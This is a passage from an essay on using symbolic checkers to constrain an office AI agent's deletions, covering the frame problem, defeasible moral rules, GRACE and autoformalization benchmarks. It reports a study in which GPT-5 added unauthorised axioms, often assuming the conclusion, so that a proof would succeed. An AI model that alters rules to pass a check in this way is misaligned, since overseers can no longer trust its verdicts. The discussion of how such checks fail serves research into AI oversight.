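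The reply is right about prohibitions on actions that the checker can recognise from the command, such as "never open personnel files". It also holds for some rules about outcomes. If the checker assumes that every harmful effect in the model will occur, a forgotten precondition can only make the checker too strict. This works only if the model lists the harmful effects and the checker does not allow an attempt merely because it predicts that the attempt will fail.

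Failed attempts can do harm. Vo and Foo discuss an example from Doherty and Kvarnström in which a passenger with a gun in his pocket tries to board a plane. The gun prevents him from boarding, and the attempt gets him arrested. In an office, a few failed logins can lock a colleague out of an account on payday. A model in which impossible actions change nothing would miss both the arrest and the lockout.

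Assuming that every action succeeds is unsafe when checking duties. "Tell the owner before you move a file" and "lock a stolen laptop's account" require the agent to achieve something, so a failed attempt leaves the duty unmet. The assumption is also unsafe for permissions that depend on a safeguard. Weld and Etzioni's planner may delete a file if it archives the file first, so whether the deletion is permitted depends on whether the archiving works. Assuming success is cautious for the deletion itself, but it could lead the check to approve deleting a file that was never archived.

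The checker could assume that harmful effects occur and protective ones don't. A planned archive would then never be enough for it to approve a deletion. It could approve the deletion after the agent had made the archive and read it back, because the safeguard would then be observed rather than predicted.

### If exceptions are rare

The other reply is that actions normally work, so it is reasonable to assume that they will, as people do every day. McCarthy thought that any intelligent program must jump to such conclusions. To show what happens otherwise, he described a man who is given a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small rowboat. The man proposes using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

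In a puzzle, the man is merely being difficult, because everyone accepts that the text mentions everything that matters. McCarthy added that someone who met these six travellers on a real riverbank would treat the same assumption as a hypothesis. He called it a rule of inference in puzzles, but wrote that "in life it is a rule of conjecture". A program could act on the conjecture at once, or first look for facts that might overturn it. A hybrid check that relies on default success assumes that the extractor's description is complete, as a puzzle's text is, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

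Assuming by default that an action will succeed is good enough where a failure shows up quickly and a second attempt can fix it. If the agent messages a colleague to say it has moved a file and the message bounces, it can resend the message with a delay of a few minutes, much as Thielscher's robot picks up the block it dropped.

Assuming that no exception applies is not good enough when the failure appears only after an irreversible step, and in these cases exceptions may not be rare. Suppose a disk holds 10,000 folders and the backups of 200 have expired, so restoring fails for 2 percent of all folders. The agent wants to delete folders that nobody has touched for years, and those are the most likely to have old backups. If there are 250 such folders and they include all 200 with expired backups, restoring fails for 80 percent of the folders the agent wants to delete.

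The agent's search for an acceptable plan can make this worse. After each refusal the agent proposes another plan, and the checker is more likely to approve a plan with an obstacle if that obstacle was never written down. Exceptions that are rare among all plans could therefore be fairly common among approved ones.

For a rule like "delete a needed folder only if you can bring it back", the office could require the agent to restore the backup to another disk as a test before deleting the original. The test would fail if the backup had expired, the encryption key was lost or an unpaid invoice had blocked access, even if the model included none of these conditions. A successful test would not show that the backup will still be there when the accountant needs it.

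## Ethical rules and their exceptions

Suppose the office lets the agent delete a folder if its owner consents, which looks easier to check than whether anybody needs the folder. The sales manager owns old_reports and replies that the agent may delete it. The extractor has correctly listed every precondition and effect of the deletion, but the deletion could still be wrong. The company might be under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents because of a lawsuit. The folder might also contain a colleague's files, or somebody might have forged the manager's reply.

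The legal hold overrides otherwise valid consent. The manager's consent doesn't cover the colleague's files, because the manager can't consent for other people. The rule lacks exceptions for both cases, so a checker would miss them even with a perfect model of the disk. In the forgery case, the rule is sound, but the extractor recorded consent that the manager never gave.

Rules therefore have their own qualification problem, which is harder to notice than the one for actions. If an extractor omits a precondition, the action eventually fails, which reveals the mistake. But the deletion still works as predicted when a rule lacks an exception, so the office learns of the error only when a court asks for the documents.

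As with the law of inertia, ordinary logic makes it awkward to add exceptions later. The top line below implies the bottom one:

```
consent(x)                 → may_delete(x)
consent(x) ∧ legal_hold(x) → may_delete(x)
```

If the office adds a second rule that forbids deletion under a legal hold, the two rules contradict each other whenever both apply. A prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including permission to delete payroll. The office could instead write "and there is no legal hold" into the first rule. It would then have to add similar conditions for colleagues' files, tax records and evidence of fraud, and the checker would have to rule out every exception before approving a deletion.

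### Duties that give way

Moral philosophers recognized this difficulty before anyone tried to program ethical rules. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), proposed that morality consists of several "prima facie" duties, each of which settles what to do only if no other duty outweighs it. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts, so the person ought to make it up to the friend afterwards.

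Ross's duties can be short because they don't contain their own exceptions. The manager's consent counts in favour of deleting old_reports, the legal hold counts against it, and the hold counts for more. But Ross gave no general formula for weighing such considerations. He thought people must judge each case as well as they can, and they may get it wrong.

A solver can detect such a conflict but not settle it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a language model find moral dilemmas in classic novels and write each one as a situation and two duties. The solver Z3 confirmed for 156 of 185 dilemmas that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This check weeds out dilemmas with an easy compromise, but it does not establish which duty should take priority or whether the model picked the right two duties.

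Ross assumed that a given consideration always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy denied this in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy argues, I have no reason at all to give it back. In the office, an owner's wish to be rid of a folder is usually a reason to delete it, but if the owner is under investigation, the same wish is a reason to keep it. Dancy concluded that moral judgment does not depend on principles, a position called particularism.

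Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the cases must share some pattern. A particularist can answer that the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write down. Brad Hooker raised a more practical objection the same year, that it is hard to rely on people who think a promise might give them no reason to act in the next case. Employees who store files on the office disk would have the same worry about an agent that decided each deletion case by case.

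Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge challenged Dancy's reasoning by arguing that even if a consideration's force depends on context, a principle can state how. For example, the pleasure an action brings might be a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic. That principle has no exceptions, although pleasure counts in some cases and not in others. Their argument seems right, and it shows that Dancy's examples don't rule out principles. It is less help to the office, which would still have to know every condition that belongs after "unless".

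In *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us About Moral Normativity?* (2009), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons connected this debate to the frame problem in its wider sense, the problem of telling which facts are relevant. Researchers had tried for decades to solve it with programs that apply general rules to explicit representations, and had failed, while people cope with it all the time. Horgan and Timmons inferred that human thought probably does not work by such rules. People can therefore master morality without exceptionless principles, which makes it more plausible that no set of such principles fully captures morality.

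The claim about mastery is the stronger of the two. Exceptionless principles might exist even if nobody thinks with them, just as a sentence can obey rules of grammar that its speaker couldn't state. Language models have since become fairly good at judging relevance in everyday situations without programmed rules for it, which fits what Horgan and Timmons said about competence. This is a concern for a hybrid check because it suggests that the extractor may be better at recognizing moral exceptions than the checker that is supposed to restrain the agent.

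### Horty's logic of reasons

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) turns something like Ross's picture into a formal system. A theory has three parts: a set W of facts, a set D of default rules, and an ordering < that ranks some defaults above others. Here is the consent case:

```
W:   consent, hold
d1:  consent → may_delete
d2:  hold    → ¬may_delete
     d1 < d2
```

The program looks for a stable set of defaults. To belong to such a set, a default must pass three tests. Its premise must be true. Its conclusion must not contradict the conclusions of the set. And no higher-ranked default with a true premise may have a contrary conclusion. A set is stable if it contains every default that passes and no others. With two defaults, there are four sets to try:

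| Set | Result of the tests | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | d2 passes but is missing | No |
| d1 | d2 outranks d1 | No |
| d2 | d2 passes and d1 fails | Yes |
| d1 and d2 | The conclusions contradict each other | No |

Only the set containing d2 is stable, so the agent may not delete the folder. Without the hold, d2's premise would be false, the set containing d1 would be the stable one, and the agent could delete the folder. Adding the hold withdraws the permission without causing a contradiction or requiring an edit to d1.

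Horty also allows one default to set another aside. If the manager consented only because a colleague threatened her, a default can imply that d1 does not apply, which is different from outweighing it. Dancy's stolen book fits the same pattern, and Horty used such cases to argue that reasons can depend on context while still following general rules.

Someone has to supply the ranking of d1 and d2. Without it, the set containing only d1 and the set containing only d2 would both be stable, one permitting the deletion and the other forbidding it. Horty's system can derive some rankings from further defaults, but someone has to write those defaults too. If the program has no information about the hold, it applies d1, just as it would assume that an unexpired backup exists.

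### The patient in the park

GRACE's moral reasoning is built on Horty's logic. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with their running example of a therapy assistant, which begins with two defaults, the second ranked above the first:

```
privacy:  if X is private information, protect X
wish:     if the patient expresses wish X, follow X
          privacy < wish
```

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has made no request, so only the privacy default applies. GRACE therefore permits only actions that protect his location, so the assistant cannot tell an emergency service where he is and does nothing. The Guard, which compares each action with the permitted kinds, allows this because doing nothing discloses no private data.

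A human adviser then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. Reporting was not among the permitted kinds of action, so GRACE traces the mistake to its rules and adds one:

```
harm:     if harm X is foreseeable, report X
          privacy < harm
```

GRACE ranks the new default above every default that applied in the criticised case (in this example, only privacy). If another patient sends the first message, the assistant can call for help.

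In the next scenario, the patient adds a request not to intervene, so all three defaults apply. The harm default defeats the privacy default, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wish, because the first message contained no wish. GRACE therefore permits either reporting the danger or leaving the patient alone, and leaves the choice to the wrapped agent, the neural network it was meant to constrain. In the example, the agent decides to call for help because this suits its goal of providing good therapy, but an agent that chose to respect the wish would also pass the check.

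The correction may also be too broad. It came from one conversation about self-harm, but it ranks reporting above privacy for every foreseeable harm. If a patient mentions plans to run a marathon on an injured knee, the new default seems to require a report, which few therapists would make. Ross could give a small harm less weight than a large one, but a fixed ranking of two rules treats them alike unless somebody splits the harm rule by severity.

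GRACE can add an exception without anyone rewriting the privacy rule, and later patients benefit. In this case, however, it does so only after leaving a patient in danger. Confidentiality rules for human therapists commonly allow disclosure to prevent serious harm, and the adviser could have avoided the failure by entering that exception at the start or by finding the gap in tests with invented patients. The method helps less when nobody has yet thought of the exception.

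Jahn and colleagues are optimistic about this because they think that what counts as a reason typically stays the same across settings, so new settings would add exceptions without undermining the older rules. Dancy would reject that assumption, and the employee who wants to delete evidence is a small example of why.

### Copying written rules into logic

Laws, contracts and staff handbooks already contain many exceptions, often because something once went wrong, so an office does not have to learn all of them from accidents. If language models could reliably translate these texts into symbolic form, a checker would have the exceptions along with the rules.

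In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested such translations on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula without access to the original rule. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model decides which step went wrong and redoes it, for up to three rounds.

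| Rules and model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding its own errors. When Claude did this instead, GPT-5.2's results rose to 91 percent on traffic and 95 percent on wildlife. Newer models have since replaced both, so results would probably be higher now.

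An unfaithful formula can still pass the test. If the first formula drops a condition, the English made from it and the second formula will lack that condition too, so the two formulas will match. A separate language model that compared each rule with its back-translation flagged about 16 percent of the rules that had passed. A rule can also fail when its first formula is faithful, because of a mistake in a later translation. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had a detail wrong. The sample is small and had only one reader, but it suggests that the first translation is often better than the test results indicate.

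No repair method fixed twenty-six of the rules, and Amrollahi and colleagues list exception clauses as one of four recurring causes. The back-translation tended to restate an exception as a positive claim, and the second formula then reversed the exception's meaning. For example, an office policy that "folders of drafts need not be kept" might become "folders of drafts must not be kept", and an agent that followed the second version would delete the folders.

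They also translated each rule on its own, although a statute can impose a duty in one section and suspend it in another. Even a perfect translation of the first section would then lack the exception.

A solver is at its best once several exceptions are in the formal policy together. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that compares a chatbot's answers with a formalised policy. Their example is a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent, which comes to $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. However, visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, and using credit caps the discount at 25 percent:

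```
low-season price less 25%      $28.125
plus processing fee            $38.125
paid with $15 of credit        $ 9.00
and with cash                  $23.125
total plus 10% tax             $35.3375
```

The senior can get in with six cents to spare. Two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct, but the solver found the combination of rules that makes it wrong.

The service's main reported result is "soundness" above 99 percent. Three language models translate each answer separately, and the service approves the answer only if the translations agree and the solver can prove it from the policy. On one benchmark, soundness was 99.4 percent. But An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. The service approved 179 answers on that benchmark, of which 10, or about one in eighteen,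 were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers. A single Claude model with extended thinking approved 622 of the correct answers, and about one in fourteen of its approvals was wrong, so the service's approvals were somewhat more reliable.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) comes closest to the office's situation, since it describes turning a written policy into rules that block an agent's actions. The rules are in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. One language model drafts them, a program checks their syntax and looks for contradictions, and a second language model checks whether they match the written policy. The test case was an agent that handles medical records under a policy of 88 rules. An earlier team had coded 23 of those rules by hand, and the automatic method covered more.

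Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. Depending on the setup, the rules blocked between 94 and 100 percent of runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record during a harmless task. They present this as a strong result, but a policy that forbade all writing would have blocked 100 percent. Many of the blocks may be right by the letter of the policy, which requires the user to confirm every write. The study did not measure how often the rules blocked the right thing.

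Comments in their code show how the rules handled some of the exceptions. The written policy bans marking a request as urgent unless the user has said it is. An early version of the rule blocked urgent requests even when the user had authorised them, and the team later corrected it. For duplicate entries, the policy requires the agent to confirm whether the user wants a new one. The recorded runs contained no such confirmations, so the Cedar rule forbids all duplicates. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure twice in one session and gets the same reading, the rule blocks the second entry as a duplicate.

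These lost exceptions belonged to prohibitions, so losing them made the checker too strict. Losing an exception to a permission, such as the consent rule, makes it too lax. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the office could add the legal hold as a separate prohibition without changing the consent rule. To add an exception to the therapy assistant's ban on disclosing a patient's location, somebody would have to rewrite the ban itself, because no new permission could override it.

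Some facts in these rules also only loosely match what the policy means. Before the agent can prescribe a drug, the user must confirm that the patient's allergies have been reviewed. A program records this confirmation when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none". Like the forged reply from the sales manager, a matching message could satisfy the rule even though nobody has confirmed the review.

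A translator might also alter a rule to reach a verdict. Kim and colleagues, whose study supplied the mistranslated "design by Max", looked for this in 303 logic problems. They found no systematic cheating when GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 translated and proved in a single pass, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. But when GPT-5 had to commit to a translation before proving the conclusion from it, it added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, contrary to its instructions. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues classified, 59 assumed the conclusion. The equivalent in the office would be a model that failed to prove a deletion permissible and added "the agent may delete old_reports" to the rules.

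A program can catch that by comparing the rules before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they occurred in the original translation. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial, and a second language model did not detect the error. This is a good reason to settle and review an office's rules before the agent proposes anything, when no particular verdict depends on them. *LeanGuard* (2026), a verified checker for agents' tool calls, uses a reviewed policy of this kind.

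### A faithful copy and a complete rule

The medals problem leaves out a fact that any reader would supply, that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Written rules leave out many such facts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement that an existing dataset had labelled as following from the clause, contradicting it, or neither. They relabelled the pairs according to strict logic. In 89 pairs, the label changed from a definite answer to "neither" because the original answer depended on something the clause did not contain.

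One clause, for example, lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, this forbids uses outside the agreement only if the agreement states that purpose, though the prohibition seems to follow from the clause alone. Trained annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, mostly about whether a clause was enough to support a conclusion.

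Language models tended to fill such gaps without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 83 percent of the pairs correctly from its own formulas, while a solver given the same formulas judged 74.5 percent correctly. Wang and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to better logic, because models often reported conclusions that did not follow from what they had written. The formulas were also incomplete, even though the researchers had told the models to write down their assumptions explicitly as formulas.

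For an ethical checker, translating a rule faithfully conflicts with covering its unstated exceptions. A faithful translation of "the agent may delete a folder if its owner consents" must omit legal holds, because the sentence does. Adding that exception would improve the rule but make the translation unfaithful. If the office's policy omits legal holds, a formula that also omits them would always pass a check that translates it back into English and compares it with the policy.

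It therefore makes sense to give a language model two separate tasks. In the first, it copies the written rule without adding anything, so that a reviewer can compare the copy with the original clause by clause. In the second, it proposes cases where the rule would give the wrong answer, and a person with the right authority accepts or rejects each one. A current model would very likely suggest legal holds, which corporate lawyers all know about. It would have more trouble with an exception specific to this office, such as the sales manager's promise to a client to keep those reports for ten years.

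## Deciding which facts are relevant

The sales manager's promise to keep those reports for ten years may well be in one of the several hundred thousand emails on the office server. If the extractor read that email, it could add the promise to the model in a single line. But it can't turn every message into formal facts before each deletion, so something has to pick out the few that matter. This is the frame problem in its wider sense. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system responds to whatever is relevant in its context.

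### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon that carries the battery. It has in memory that the bomb is on the same wagon, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come out too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. Its bomb explodes while it is still adding to the list of implications to ignore.

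Checking facts one at a time for relevance is no quicker than thinking about them. People manage without doing this. Dennett points out that to make a midnight snack, he has to know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, but he doesn't review these facts. Yet if somebody told him the turkey was poisoned, he would change his plan at once.

Reiter's solution to the technical frame problem would help the first two robots. With his axioms, R1D1 could treat the colour of the walls as unchanged without a separate axiom about wagons and paint. R1 would foresee the explosion if its model also included the fact that a wagon carries its load. But Reiter's method starts from a list of fluents and the actions that change them, and it doesn't provide a way to choose that list. The logic works equally well whether or not the office agent's 50 fluents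 include promises to clients.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a joke by Jerry Fodor, who called every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was switched on. Switching it off therefore changed an astronomical number of facts. One short axiom can describe what happens to fridgeons, but the modeller has no axiom for deciding to leave them out.

### Anything might matter

Fodor also argued that nobody can limit in advance what will turn out to be relevant. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) sorts mental processes by the information they can use. A blink is "encapsulated" because it can't use what you know about the situation. If an old friend jabs a finger at your eye, you blink even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. Higher thought is not encapsulated and, like scientific discovery, often connects subjects that look unrelated. For example, news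 that a client has gone bankrupt is highly relevant to old_reports if a court may soon ask for that client's invoices, even though the news seems to have nothing to do with disk space.

Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion by watching AI researchers at MIT in the 1960s. Marvin Minsky, who ran the laboratory, thought that a few million stored facts would give a computer common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that storing the facts would be easier than finding the ones that mattered in a given situation. Minsky proposed "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts normally relevant there. But a program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, for which it would need another frame, and so on without end. According to Dreyfus, programmers avoided this regress by retreating to "micro-worlds",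 in which they had fixed the relevant features beforehand. The folder model is also a micro-world, since its relevant features are fixed beforehand as three fluents.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version of the frame problem the "loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations and advise against taking it too seriously, though they think his concerns deserve an answer. People often overlook relevant facts, after all, and still manage. Fodor replied that pointing to human limits doesn't explain where people draw the line between what they consider and what they ignore. That seems right as a point about psychology, but an engineer could use a good enough line without being able to explain it.

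### What language models bring

The best argument for hybrid designs is that a language model can make the judgments of relevance that the builders of older systems had to supply themselves. It has learned from a vast number of texts in which people mention what matters and leave out what doesn't. Nobody had to write it a frame for office clear-outs, and it recognises one without consulting an explicit rule, so Dreyfus's regress doesn't obviously arise, though some philosophers think a version of the problem returns for neural networks. If someone asks a current model what could go wrong with deleting an old folder, it will very likely mention audits, lawsuits and links from other files, and suggest where to look for them. The solver can then apply the rules to whatever is found.

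*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers some evidence that a model may recognise many more moral considerations than it mentions. Earlier researchers had scored models' free-form answers to moral dilemmas against rubrics in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover, and the results were disappointing. Zhu and Lazar instead had the models write rubrics themselves. On 100 of the dilemmas, the rubrics from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' content, while free-form answers from the same models covered only 68 to 72 percent. An extractor might therefore do better if it drew up a checklist of considerations before writing any formal facts.

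These figures warrant caution. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 percent, which suggests that fairly generic points can match much of a rubric. "Consider everyone affected" is good advice about old_reports, but an agent could follow it without identifying the accountant. Each dilemma was also a short text in which somebody had already gathered the facts.

### What never reaches the checker

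Fodor described a mental module as a special-purpose computer with its own private database. A symbolic checker is exactly that. It is fast and predictable because it uses nothing except the facts it receives, and for the same reason it can't notice when one is missing. Compare two extractors, one that searched for promises to clients and found none, and one that never thought of promises:

| What the extractor did | What the model contains | Verdict |
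|---|---|---|
| Looked for a promise and found none | promised(old_reports) = false | Permitted |
| Never looked | No fluent for promises | Permitted |

The proof of the second verdict is as good as the proof of the first. The solver adds rigour to every step except the one where the mistake occurred, and this is the most serious objection to the design.

A language model judging the deletion without a symbolic checker might bring up, partway through its reasoning, that companies make promises about records, and go back to check for one. If an extractor has already passed its facts to a symbolic checker, a consideration that comes up later has no effect on the verdict.

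The office can partly fix this by making the extractor answer a fixed list of questions before every deletion (is there a legal hold, has anyone promised to keep the folder, who opened it last?) and having the checker block the deletion if an answer is missing. That would catch the usual hazards, and any office that uses such an agent should probably do it. But the list is another micro-world, so it won't help with the bankrupt client unless somebody thought of bankruptcy when writing the questions.

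How much the objection matters therefore depends on how often extractors miss facts that would have changed the verdict.

### Facts already on the page

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) is the most direct attempt to test language models on the frame problem, but also one of the weakest. Oka asked 13 models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts, including a broken-down car, free ice cream at a shopping mall, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must decide which facts affect the route. Oka then adds that a path near the café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

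Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Most of the small open models scored 10 or less. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to show substantial ability to handle the problem.

The test can't support much of that. It has one scenario and no human scores for comparison, and the only judge was also one of the systems tested. The prompt has no map, so nobody can tell whether the collapsing building is near the route. Most importantly, the test supplies a list of ten facts to sort, which R2D1 could have done in time, while the frame problem is hard because no such list is given.

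Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) address this weakness in *Discerning What Matters*. They argue that the short stories in most moral tests make it much easier for the model to tell which facts are relevant. The writer uses loaded verbs such as "steal", ends on a dilemma, and leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, so a reader can assume that the remaining details matter.

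Their first experiment used 12 published stories of this kind. Six language models and a group of ordinary people identified the morally relevant features of each, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. The second used 12 new stories, stripped of loaded language and padded with irrelevant detail, with 586 assessors. Converted from the study's statistical estimates, these are the chances that an assessor would prefer the model's list of features to the human one:

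| Model | Published stories | New, noisy stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The models did worse on the noisy stories, which Kilov and colleagues call a striking reversal, but half of them still did about as well as people. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else, which may mean that ordinary people are good at the task or that the assessors couldn't recognise a better answer. All six models are now well out of date.

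### Noise and car washes

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested whether unrelated emotional material changes a model's moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar report that it found shifts of more than 30 percent, even in cases with little moral ambiguity. But Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that ran the noisy-story experiment, have since reached a more positive conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, they had eight newer models list the relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added noise such as unrelated stories and old chat logs. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but hardly changed their content. On a scale where identical meaning scores 1, the average similarity between the clean and noisy lists was 0.80 to 0.86, compared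 with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

An ethical checker needs more than stable output. The 2026 study acknowledges that a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. An average score can also hide the one omission that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them match features in the noisy list at 0.87. The tenth, the promise to the client, is missing from the noisy list, and its closest match there scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.84. If the model missed the promise in both versions, the omission would not lower the score.

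*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the following question to a social media post: should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? Four chatbots recommended walking, and people discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this mistake to salience bias, in which the stated distance draws attention away from the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

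Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, noticed that "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model might recommend driving everywhere. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right answer, for example by changing a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. Selectivity is the rate at which a model respects the constraint when it applies, minus the rate at which it does so when it doesn't:

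| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

In an ethical check, the first kind of error would let a harmful action through and the second would block a harmless one. The better models rarely made the first kind, except in car-wash cases, where something has to be physically present. Across all ten models, 73 percent of answers were right in those cases and at least 92 percent in the others. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

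Li and colleagues also told four of the models to list the necessary conditions before answering, which is close to what an extractor does. The instruction didn't clearly help any of them, and GPT-5.4 became slightly less selective because it applied more constraints that weren't there. This makes a checklist look somewhat less promising.

In all these tests, the prompt contained everything the model needed apart from general knowledge, but an agent would have to discover the accountant's audit for itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios in which a simple request comes with a hidden constraint, such as a privacy boundary or a risk of catastrophe, that the agent can discover by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios in February 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Language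 models also simulated the environments, so errors in the simulation may have caused some of the failures. Even so, this test is the closest to the office's problem, and its result is by far the least reassuring.

### What would count as solved

If Fodor is right, no test can show that a system will always find what is relevant, because the next case may depend on a kind of fact that no test included. An office could settle for evidence that the whole system, extractor and checker together, seldom approves a deletion when there is a decisive fact against it.

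A convincing test would combine paired cases, as in Li and colleagues, with hidden facts, as in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter. Two copies of an office's files would both contain an old email promising a client to keep the reports, but in one copy the client later releases the office from the promise. Nothing would point the agent to either message, and its verdict should differ between the copies, just as Dennett's plan for a snack would change if he heard about the turkey. Other pairs would differ only in an irrelevant fact, and the verdict should stay the same. Experienced records managers would search the same files, so that the office could compare the agent with the people it might otherwise ask.

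The number of pairs matters too. Even if the system made no mistakes on 300 independent cases with a decisive fact to find, its true miss rate could be about 1 percent, because a system with that rate would have a roughly 5 percent chance of getting all 300 right ((1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It would then lose about 20 of 2,000 folders that somebody had a good reason to keep. The estimate would hold only for offices like the ones in the test, so people would have to keep checking a sample of the approved deletions by hand before the files were permanently deleted.

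## How accurately language models write action models

Suppose the extractor has found from the office's files that the payroll report reads from the old_reports folder. It still has to write that link into the world model, either as an effect of deleting the folder or as a general law about reports. Researchers have tested how well language models write such rules for puzzles, games, robots and a few workplace situations. Most of what a strong model writes now runs without errors. It is harder to establish whether the rules describe the situation correctly, and the answer depends a lot on how the researchers score them.

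### From an English sentence to a PDDL action

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, gave language models English descriptions of small worlds and asked for action models in PDDL. In one of these worlds, a robot walks around a grid and unlocks doors. The description introduces the fluents, but its only information about one of the actions is that the robot can move from one place to another. With the variables renamed, the reference version of that action is:

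```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (place ?from) (place ?to) (at-robot ?from)
                     (conn ?from ?to) (open ?to))
  :effect       (and (at-robot ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))))
```

The robot can make the move if it is at the first place, the two places are connected, and the second one is open. Afterwards it is at the second place and no longer at the first, and every other fluent keeps its value. The English sentence mentions neither the connection nor the open door, so the language model must infer both. If the language model leaves out `(open ?to)`, the action model will allow the robot to move through a locked door.

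Researchers score the results in four main ways:

| Measure | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Whether a parser or simulator accepts the model | Whether the model is true |
| F1 on preconditions and effects | How many of the listed conditions and changes match a reference | How much each one matters |
| Agreement with a whole reference model | Whether the same actions lead to the same states | Whether a different division into states is just as sound |
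| Test plans | Whether plans made with the model work in the real environment | Effects that no test goal mentions |

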